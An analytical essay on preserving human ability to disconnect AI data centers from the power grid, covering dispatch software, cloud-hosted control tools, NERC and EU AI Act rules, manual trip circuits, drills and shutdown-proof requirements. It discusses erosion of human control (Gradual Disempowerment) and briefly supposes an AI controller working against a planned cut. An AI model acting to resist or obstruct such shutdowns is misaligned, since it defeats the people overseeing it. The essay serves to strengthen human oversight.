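Human authority to disconnect AI data centers could begin to erode through the way control-room software defines a safe action. Dispatch programs typically assign a cost to leaving customers without power. At $10,000 per lost megawatt-hour, disconnecting a 1,000 MW campus for an hour counts as a $10 million loss. If the reason for disconnecting the campus lies outside the grid, the program has no benefit to weigh against that loss, so it would rank the order as a bad choice every time unless engineers had anticipated the reason and added it.

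Companies would also need fewer people. Staffing one control room desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and closer to five with leave and training. A company that closed a desk because software had taken over its work would save about five salaries but lose five people who could have studied a disconnection by hand. The ability to open breakers would suffer last, since even one dispatcher could open eight in about four minutes.

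Meanwhile, more hospitals, banks and government offices would come to rely on services that run in the data centers. Suppose officials compare the cost of a disconnection, L, with the harm they expect to prevent. If H is the harm from the danger and p is the probability that the danger is real, they should disconnect the site when:

p × H > L

If the harm that disconnection would prevent (H) is $100 billion and the loss it would cause (L) is $1 billion, a 1% probability of that harm is enough to justify disconnecting. If dependence on the data center raises L to $20 billion, officials need to be 20% sure. They then need twenty times as much confidence to use the same law, and evidence of a new kind of danger is usually weak at first.

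Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people can influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because those systems need human work and cooperation. As AI replaces human work, the systems need people less. Losing influence over one system then makes it harder to correct the others, and people may eventually be unable to recover control. They argue that this could happen through gradual improvements in AI, without any system seeking power.

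The argument about control rooms applies the same idea on a small scale. Trained operators have more say in how a grid runs when it needs hundreds of them than when it needs only a few. But *Gradual Disempowerment* is a theoretical paper about whole societies, so it doesn't measure what happens in control rooms and can't establish how fast any particular utility would lose the ability to act.

A separate proposal would use control over electricity to make AI safer. Its supporters point out that the largest AI sites need grid connections, substations and permits, which governments already regulate. Officials could ask what a site is for before connecting it, require proof that its shutdown controls work, and plan in advance how to cut its power in an emergency. Supporters present this as an extra layer of protection alongside controls on chips and AI models, and they accept that it would do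 little about AI that runs on small, scattered or foreign computers.

Gradual erosion would weaken ordered disconnection most at large, visible sites, where supporters expect it to be strongest. The economy would also miss those sites' services most. If the proposal is right about the value of visibility, that is a reason to find out which services depend on a site before L grows.

Recent events give some reason to doubt that erosion is under way. In 2026, Texas froze new connections, PJM tried to make new data centers the first to be cut, but FERC rejected the plan, and several grid operators proposed services for customers who agree to regular curtailment. Companies whose data centers cut demand every few weeks will learn to move urgent work elsewhere, which keeps L low. Grid operators would also get regular practice with curtailment. The erosion argument is more convincing for sites with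 firm service and critical customers, because nobody interrupts them.

### Grid software inside the data centers

Dependence on AI would be hardest to manage if the control room's software ran in the data centers that officials wanted to disconnect. Utilities increasingly buy software as a cloud service, which runs on the provider's computers. Disconnecting the provider's data centers could then disable tools that operators were using to carry out the order.

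Suppose a cloud company runs three data centers in a region, each at 60% of its capacity. Together they do 1.8 sites' worth of work. If operators disconnect one and its computers stop, the other two can handle all the work. If they disconnect two, the remaining site can handle only 1.0 sites' worth, so the company has to drop or move about 44% of the work. Whether the grid software keeps running depends on the utility's contract and on how quickly the company can restart the software elsewhere.

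An order to disconnect one campus would probably cause no such problem, because cloud companies design their services to survive the loss of a site. The order for ten sites is more dangerous, since one company might own several of them. The software could also fail partway through the disconnection, after the first groups had left the grid and while operators were still rebalancing it.

Backup generators would keep the utility's software running after a disconnection until somebody shut the generators down. AI assistants are more vulnerable to losing grid power, because some new AI sites have no backup power for their processors.

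A utility might not know whether its control room software runs in a data center it is ordered to disconnect. In *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, a late 2025 Energy Central article, the consultant Tom Alrich explains that cloud companies spread a program across several data centers and often move it between them. He concludes that a utility has no way to find out where its system is at a given moment. A dispatcher given a list of ten sites to disconnect could not check whether the control room's software was running at any of them.

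A company that sells alarm software may not know either, if it rents its computers from a larger company. On December 1, 2026, the US Department of Energy published a 244-page voluntary guide to the risks of cloud services in energy operations. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) notes that much of the guide covers who is responsible for what, including cases where the customer can't see which other companies the provider relies on. The guide asks energy companies to decide formally whether to use the cloud at all, and allows for the answer to be no.

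### What the security rules allow in 2026

North American security rules currently keep this problem out of the largest control rooms, mostly by accident. NERC's mandatory cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, sort control centers by how much damage their loss could do. According to Firestone's *Understanding NERC Impact Ratings and Compliance Timing for Generation Control Facilities*, the high-impact group includes reliability coordinators such as PJM and certain transmission operators. A center that controls 1,500 MW or more of generation typically has medium impact, and smaller ones have low impact.

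None of the standards mentions the cloud. NERC's drafters wrote most of the current terms between 2010 and 2012 and assumed that a utility would own its equipment and keep it on its own premises. A utility with high- or medium-impact systems must therefore show that each device meets the rules. Alrich argues that a utility using a cloud service would probably need evidence about every machine that ran the software during a three-year audit period, and that no cloud company would provide it.

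In practice, the rules nearly ban cloud use for those systems. Alrich wrote in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* in January 2026 that larger utilities can't monitor and operate the grid from the cloud without risking violations of many requirements. Kroposki's slides overstate this as "no cloud service allowed". Low-impact control centers may use the cloud, and a handful do. Since January 2024, the rules have also allowed utilities to store sensitive information about their control systems there. Texas RE's *Grid Transformation* identifies two standards they must follow, one on protecting that information and one on controlling access to it.

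| System | Cloud hosting in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Energy management system in a large grid operator's control room | Effectively barred |
| Control center for 1,500 MW or more of power plants | Effectively barred |
| Smaller, low-impact control center | Allowed, but rare |
| Storage of control system information | Allowed, with conditions |
| Advisory tools with no rapid effect on the grid | Probably outside the main restrictions |

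The last row is an inference from the definition of a regulated system, which covers any system whose failure or misuse could affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A forecast for next week almost certainly falls outside it. An alarm assistant that only summarizes might too, because a person decides what to do with the summary. At the default stage, operators would act on the assistant's recommendations within minutes, so the argument for exempting it would be much weaker. A utility could therefore adopt a cloud assistant as a harmless advisory tool and come to rely on it before anyone reconsidered whether the rules applied.

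Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) reports that most of the procedures FERC's auditors examined met the requirements, but that the auditors advised companies to evaluate the compliance risk of using cloud services.

Some control centers are also growing too large for their exemption. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (Folkerth, 2026) describes smaller companies that use the cloud to run control centers for power plants and are now crossing the 1,500 MW threshold. Folkerth is on the team writing new rules, but the views in his slides are his own.

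That team plans a second set of standards, the 100 series, alongside the existing ones. A utility could keep its current systems under the old rules but would have to use the new ones for any system with a cloud component. The new rules would set security goals and leave the utility to explain how it meets them in a written plan for each system. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) points out that the provider would hold much of the evidence, so a utility's contract would have to require the provider to share it.

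The change is partly about AI, since NERC (2024) argued in its December 2024 request for the project that the grid will need methods such as machine learning, which require scalable computing power. In comments on the project, the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams and power plants in the western states, recommended using the cloud only to monitor equipment, not control it, with hardware that lets data flow in one direction (NERC, 2024). If the cloud failed, operators would then lose information but could still control their equipment.

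The new rules are still being drafted. The team circulated draft text for informal comment from July 8 to August 21, 2026, and HSI, in *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), expected formal balloting later in the year. According to Morgan Lewis, the goal is to finish by the end of 2027. FERC would then have to approve the standards, and utilities would need time to comply. A separate group of 11 revised standards on virtualization, which lets one physical machine act as several, takes effect on July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Ampyx Cyber wrote on December 3 that the compliance questions about the cloud were unchanged.

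For now, the circular case can affect advisory tools, business software and small control centers, but probably not the system a PJM dispatcher uses to study the grid or the one a large utility uses to open breakers. The new rules could change that within a few years. Neither Folkerth's nor Morgan Lewis' account of them mentions a requirement that a utility find out whether its software runs in a data center it might have to disconnect.

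### Objections

Opening a breaker requires no machine learning, so disconnecting a single campus would be largely independent of AI. The eastern grid has already absorbed a much larger sudden loss, so PJM could probably disconnect a 1,000 MW campus even if every advisory tool had failed. The ten-site order in Texas is harder because operators have to keep the grid balanced for most of an hour while demand falls in steps. They need dispatch software for that, so the order could depend on AI if no conventional version is still available.

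A crew can also open the breakers by hand, which is a good fallback when the order allows several hours. If the order allowed only one hour, and crews took 40 minutes to arrive and 10 minutes to switch, each crew could handle only one site. The three utilities would then need ten crews ready at the same time to disconnect all ten sites. The fallback therefore depends on how many field workers the utilities keep, and automation may influence that decision.

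Another objection is that law and backup generators obstruct a disconnection long before automation does. The tables support this, since the order is contested even at the advice stage. Generators are an even bigger obstacle if the goal is to stop the computing. Most of a limited budget for improving disconnections today should go to legal authority and backup power.

Automation still deserves some attention now because it could take longer to reverse. A legislature can change a statute in weeks if it wants to, and a trained team can shut down generators on the day of an order, but rebuilding a staff of experienced operators would take years. Changing the technical rules is also slow. NERC's cloud project began in July 2024, and its target completion date is about three and a half years later, not counting time for approval and compliance.

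Distributed computing limits what a disconnection can achieve, particularly for AI systems already in use, so it could make delays or disputes over an order less important. An AI service that runs in dozens of places keeps going when one site loses power, and opening a breaker at a large data center doesn't stop software that can run on a small cluster. Disconnection has the most effect on training the largest models, which still takes a great deal of power, often concentrated in a few places.

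Spreading the computing across many sites also makes an order harder to carry out. If the 5,000 MW in the example came from 100 sites of 50 MW with two lines each, dispatchers would have to open 200 breakers. At 30 seconds each, that would take 100 minutes, or about 33 minutes if the three utilities divided the work evenly. Each cut would have little effect on the grid, so operators could open breakers continuously instead of waiting between groups, with power plants reducing output as demand fell.

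The utilities would first have to know which sites to disconnect. PJM's registry, due to open on October 12, 2026 according to Fox 32 Chicago, covers customers of 50 MW or more. NERC's proposed standards for computing loads use the same threshold and apply only to sites connected at 100,000 volts or more. The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). A 40 MW data center would fall below both size thresholds, so officials trying to find it would have to ask each utility to search its own customer records.

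## Which rules and designs keep the decision with people?

In 2026, regulators began collecting information about the AI that utilities use, and from December 2027 a European law will require human oversight of some of it. None of these rules directly covers an order to disconnect a customer. Whether people can still carry out that order depends more on how utilities build their equipment and how often they practice than on these rules.

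### Inquiries in New York and Connecticut

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, as Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Twice a year, utilities must report how they use AI and which types, such as machine learning or generative AI, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. They had 60 days, until mid-November, to file the first reports. National Grid said it would provide the inventory. News coverage does not seem to have described what the first reports contain.

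The order requires utilities only to report, not to keep a manual fallback. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further rules it needs. The state's grid operator answers mainly to FERC.

The commission could ask each utility which AI tools its dispatchers would use to disconnect a data center, what would replace those tools, and how long the job took in the last exercise without them. The answers could show whether dispatchers can disconnect a data center without AI, which a list of tools can't. They would also let the commission apply the tests for slowness and for dependence on AI from outside the company.

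Regulators may have time to act before a new tool becomes essential. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 84% of the US utility innovation leaders surveyed said their organizations take more than a year to move a project from pilot to full use. If New York's reports include pilots, the commission should see most tools at least twice before full use.

On October 13, 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* reports that the request covers the purpose of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the use of outside suppliers, and that it names grid operations as a subject. The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision.

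The petition's examples of AI failure come from forecasting, such as California wildfires that grew ten times larger than a utility's AI had forecast. These are a good reason to check forecasts, but they aren't evidence that AI has interfered with switching. Two Connecticut state senators have separately called for utilities to testify in 2027 about their plans for widespread technology failures, according to WSHU's *CT legislators want assurances utility companies are prepared for service outages* (2026). That hearing would be a good place to ask how long a utility could run without its usual software.

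### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that these include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt the economy. A July 2026 amendment delayed these duties until December 2, 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The Act will generally cover systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly.

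The Act binds both a system's supplier and the company that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

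The stop button turns off the AI tool in the control room. It doesn't disconnect a data center, and Article 14 gives dispatchers no new power to do so. The button could still help with a disconnection, because the dispatcher would have a legal guarantee of being able to stop a learned voltage controller that began working against a planned cut. The supplier would have to define a safe state for that tool, perhaps holding the last settings or handing over to a conventional program.

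The EU AI Act may not cover the most important tools. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's introductory text, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. The grid can't run without dispatch, so a machine-learning dispatch program might fall outside this definition. A separate program that keeps transformers from overheating would fit it better.

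The European Commission published draft guidelines on the EU AI Act's high-risk categories on May 19, 2026, according to Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines*. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the draft, says the route into the high-risk category for infrastructure is narrow. An AI assistant that summarizes alarms or recommends load shedding could therefore fall outside that category, even if operators came to follow its advice by default.

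The duty on automation bias is also hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law relies too heavily on suppliers and does too little about design and working conditions that cause the bias. A supplier can warn operators in a manual about overreliance, but the grid company decides how many alarms each operator handles and whether operators must justify rejecting the software's advice. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, but has no equivalent rule for grids.

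### Voluntary guidance

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It covers grid control systems but is not binding. The guidance keeps people responsible for safety and warns that staff may lose manual skills if they rely on AI. It recommends ways to bypass an AI system that fails, and discourages using language models for safety decisions. It also recommends sending data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network.

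That last recommendation would do the most to protect a dispatcher's decision to disconnect a data center. An AI system that can receive measurements but has no route for sending commands can't close a breaker that a dispatcher has opened, though it could still mislead the dispatcher.

India's government has made a similar commitment in general terms and without legal force. Pralhad Joshi, the minister for renewable energy, told a conference on bringing more AI into the power sector that human oversight "must remain central to the critical grid operations", according to Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance*.

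A 2026 journal paper proposes a much more detailed governance framework, AAIGF-E, with 111 controls. A framework that long can help an auditor find gaps, but spending one working day a year documenting each control would take about half of one employee's time, before any testing. A small utility might learn more about disconnection by spending a few of those days on an exercise.

### A separate way to trip the breaker

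A utility can protect its ability to physically disconnect a data center by installing a second trip circuit that doesn't use its control software. A dispatcher would turn a key on a control room panel, sending a signal over a dedicated communication link to a lockout relay in the substation. The relay would open every breaker feeding the data center and hold them open. Utilities already use similar links in a scheme called direct transfer trip, which opens a distant breaker when a relay detects a fault.

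The US nuclear industry has learned why the two paths need to differ. On February 25, 1983, two breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open after an automatic signal to shut down the reactor. Operators shut it down by hand about 25 seconds later. The manual command worked because it also energized a second trip mechanism on each breaker, which the automatic signal didn't use. US regulators later required many reactors to have a backup shutdown system of a different design.

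A dedicated circuit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly for the communication link, but this is small compared with the cost of a large data center. Its main weakness is that it adds another way for a breaker to open by mistake. Engineers can reduce that risk by using several channels and requiring a signal from more than one before the breaker opens.

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance in a year of sending a false trip signal, and a 1% chance of developing a hidden fault that would stop it working when needed. If the faults are independent and persist until an annual inspection, the risks are:

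| Arrangement | False trip in a year | Failure by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can trip | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Across 100 campuses, single channels would cause about one false trip a year, while the three-channel arrangement would cause about one every 34 years. This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but three channels that share a cable or a faulty software update could all fail together.

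### Crews, local software and shifts without AI

Switching by hand on site works even if the control room has lost all its links, but it needs people nearby. In the earlier example, disconnecting ten sites by hand within an hour took ten crews. If each crew had two people and the utilities staffed every position around the clock, they would need about 100 employees, who would cost $15 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. Crews normally do other work, so the extra cost could be much lower, but only if that work kept them close to the data centers.

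Running control room tools on the operator's own machines protects the tools from the loss of a distant data center, if the program, the model and the data all stay in the control center. The operator must buy and maintain the computers, and may have to accept a smaller model than a cloud company could offer. Some local programs also stop working if they can't contact the supplier to check a license. An operator can test for this by disconnecting the control center from outside networks for a day.

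Local software can still give bad advice, and operators can still forget how to work without it. The usual remedy is practice, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often for this reason. A grid operator could similarly turn off its machine learning tools for one shift a month and work from SCADA, the conventional energy management system and a simpler forecast.

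Regular shifts without AI would cost less than employing standby crews. If a control room had five teams and each worked one 12-hour shift a month without AI, with one extra operator, the added work would be 720 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. The company would also have to keep its older programs up to date, since staff can't fall back on a dispatch program that no longer matches the grid.

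Managers would naturally choose quiet days for these shifts, so operators would practice when they needed the software least. Simulator sessions can add practice with windy nights and failed lines. The Polish study of doctors suggests that companies should begin this practice before skills fade, but there seem to be no published measurements of how much it helps grid operators.

### Timed disconnection drills

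Drills can measure how quickly a utility can disconnect a data center. A utility could start with a telephone exercise, timing how long an order takes to reach the dispatcher and how long it takes to hear back from everyone who must agree to it. In the next exercise, the dispatcher would find the substation on the SCADA display and select the breakers without operating them. Before a live test, the data center would switch to its generators so that opening the breakers did not disturb the grid.

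North American control rooms already prepare for the loss of a building. A NERC standard requires transmission operators and other main operating centers to have a backup that can take over within two hours. They must test the plan every year, measure how long the change takes and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. The primary and backup centers must not depend on each other, but a company could still install the same AI software in both, so a single software fault could affect both at once. Operators could add a disconnection exercise, with the AI tools off, to this annual test with little extra organization.

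No utility appears to have published a timed drill of disconnecting a named AI data center. The closest published figures come from other situations.

| Event | Time | Main difference from a disconnection order |
|---|---|---|
| Crews restoring local grids in Ukraine, 2015 | 1 to 6 hours | Crews were closing breakers to restore customers |
| ERCOT ordering 10,500 MW of load shed, February 2021 | About an hour | Utilities chose the circuits |
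| AI software reducing a UK data center's power by over a third, 2025 | Under a minute | The software had to cooperate, and the computers stayed on |

The Texas cuts are the best evidence that human orders can work at scale, because operators gave the orders by telephone during a real emergency. But utilities had planned for rotating outages, and their authority was clear. The British figure comes from National Grid Partners, which has invested in the company whose software ran the trial.

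Every drill that switches live equipment carries a small risk of opening the wrong breaker, and data center owners would object to losing part of their supply for an exercise. A utility could reduce both problems by testing one incoming line at a time while the other carried the load. That would show that each breaker works, but not how the site and the grid respond when both lines open.

### Orders agreed in advance

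Equipment and practice can't settle whether a disconnection order is lawful, but utilities and government could settle some of that by drafting the order before anyone needs it. The draft would name the officials who can issue it, the grounds they may use, the sites and breakers it covers and the date it expires. It would also give the dispatcher a way to check that the caller is genuine, such as calling back on a number both sides already hold. Lawyers could then take months to settle the wording without delaying a disconnection.

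In 2018, Paul Stockton, a former US assistant secretary of defense, proposed template orders of this kind for grid security emergencies under Section 215A of the Federal Power Act. The Department of Energy adopted procedures for issuing such orders the same year. Neither was written with dangerous AI in mind, but a template could cover an AI system breaking into grid controls.

An agreement can't give officials a power that Congress or a state legislature has withheld, so it might not help with an AI system that threatened people but not the grid. The data center's owner could still sue, but a court would have a written standard to apply. The list of sites would need regular updating because owners add lines and generators.

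### Proof of shutdown before connection

Supporters of using electricity controls to make AI safer want large sites to prove they have a working shutdown procedure before connecting to the grid. An owner that refused could lose its place in the queue, its firm service or permission to expand. A separate authority would check the procedure and tell the utility that it could connect the site, much as an electrical inspector approves a new building before the utility turns on the power. The grid operator would not have to judge whether an AI system was dangerous.

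In the test for a 200 MW campus with two incoming lines and 80 generators, the utility might open the breakers on both lines, which would move the computers to backup power. Staff would then stop the generators and disconnect the batteries. Inspectors would record how long the power reaching the computers takes to fall to zero. Testing before customers move in would cost little, and later tests could cover one building at a time.

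Regulators already attach similar conditions. Québec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more. Different cost rules apply if a customer who asked for power for another purpose is found to be mining within five years of connecting. Ireland requires new data centers to provide new electricity generation. These examples show that a utility can ask what a computer site is for and check the answer later, but neither involves shutting the site down.

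This is the only proposal here that deals directly with backup power. It could also reduce disputes over orders, because the owner could agree in the connection contract to a shutdown on stated grounds. PJM's experience suggests that federal regulators accept voluntary terms more readily than imposed ones, though states would probably control most of these contracts.

The condition would not affect sites that are already connected unless they wanted more power. An owner could also avoid it by building a gas plant and staying off the grid, or by dividing the computing among sites below the size threshold. Approval would have to expire, because a site that passed a test in 2027 might not pass in 2030 if the owner had since added generators. The disconnection equipment that Texas requires at new large sites serves part of the same purpose, but it cuts off only the grid supply.

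### The risks of an easier off switch

Controls that let authorized people disconnect a data center faster can also help attackers do so. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 opened breakers through the utilities' own remote controls. In 2010, Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of the University of Cambridge warned that putting remote off switches in millions of household electricity meters would create a similar weakness, because anyone who gained control of the commands could cut off a country's power. A trip panel for a few dozen data centers is a much smaller target, but each switch would control far more power than a household meter does.

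Governments can also misuse the power to disconnect data centers. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to cut off the country during mass protests, and the main providers went offline within about 15 minutes. Vodafone said that Egyptian law allowed the authorities to issue the order and required the company to comply. The case is good evidence that orders with settled legal authority can work quickly, but it is also the strongest reason to limit them. A government with the same power over data centers could take a newspaper's website or an opposition party's records offline by claiming that an AI system at the site was dangerous.

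One protection is to require two organizations to carry out a disconnection. An official could issue the order, but only the utility's dispatcher could open the breakers, and both would leave a record. The law could also make the order expire within days and guarantee the owner a quick hearing, as Congress did for coal mines. These limits apply after the disconnection, so they wouldn't delay it in a genuine emergency. They would do little against a government that ignored its own courts.

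A hardware timer could limit how much load an intruder disconnects with the trip panel. If the panel for the Texas grid allowed no more than 1,000 MW to be disconnected every 15 minutes, an intruder could not use it to approach ERCOT's 3,200 MW limit all at once, and staff would have time to notice the first loss. Officials carrying out the earlier order for ten sites would have been disconnecting them at about that pace anyway. The timer would not protect against commands sent through SCADA, so the utility would need a similar limit there, with an exception for faults that relays have to clear immediately.

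Another objection is cost, most of which customers would pay through their bills. Data center owners could pay for the trip circuits and shutdown tests at their own sites, which serve no one else. Field crews and AI-free shifts are easier to justify charging to all customers because they also help after storms and cyberattacks. A utility that can afford only one of these measures could start with a telephone drill, which needs no new equipment and would show whether legal review or the switching takes longer.
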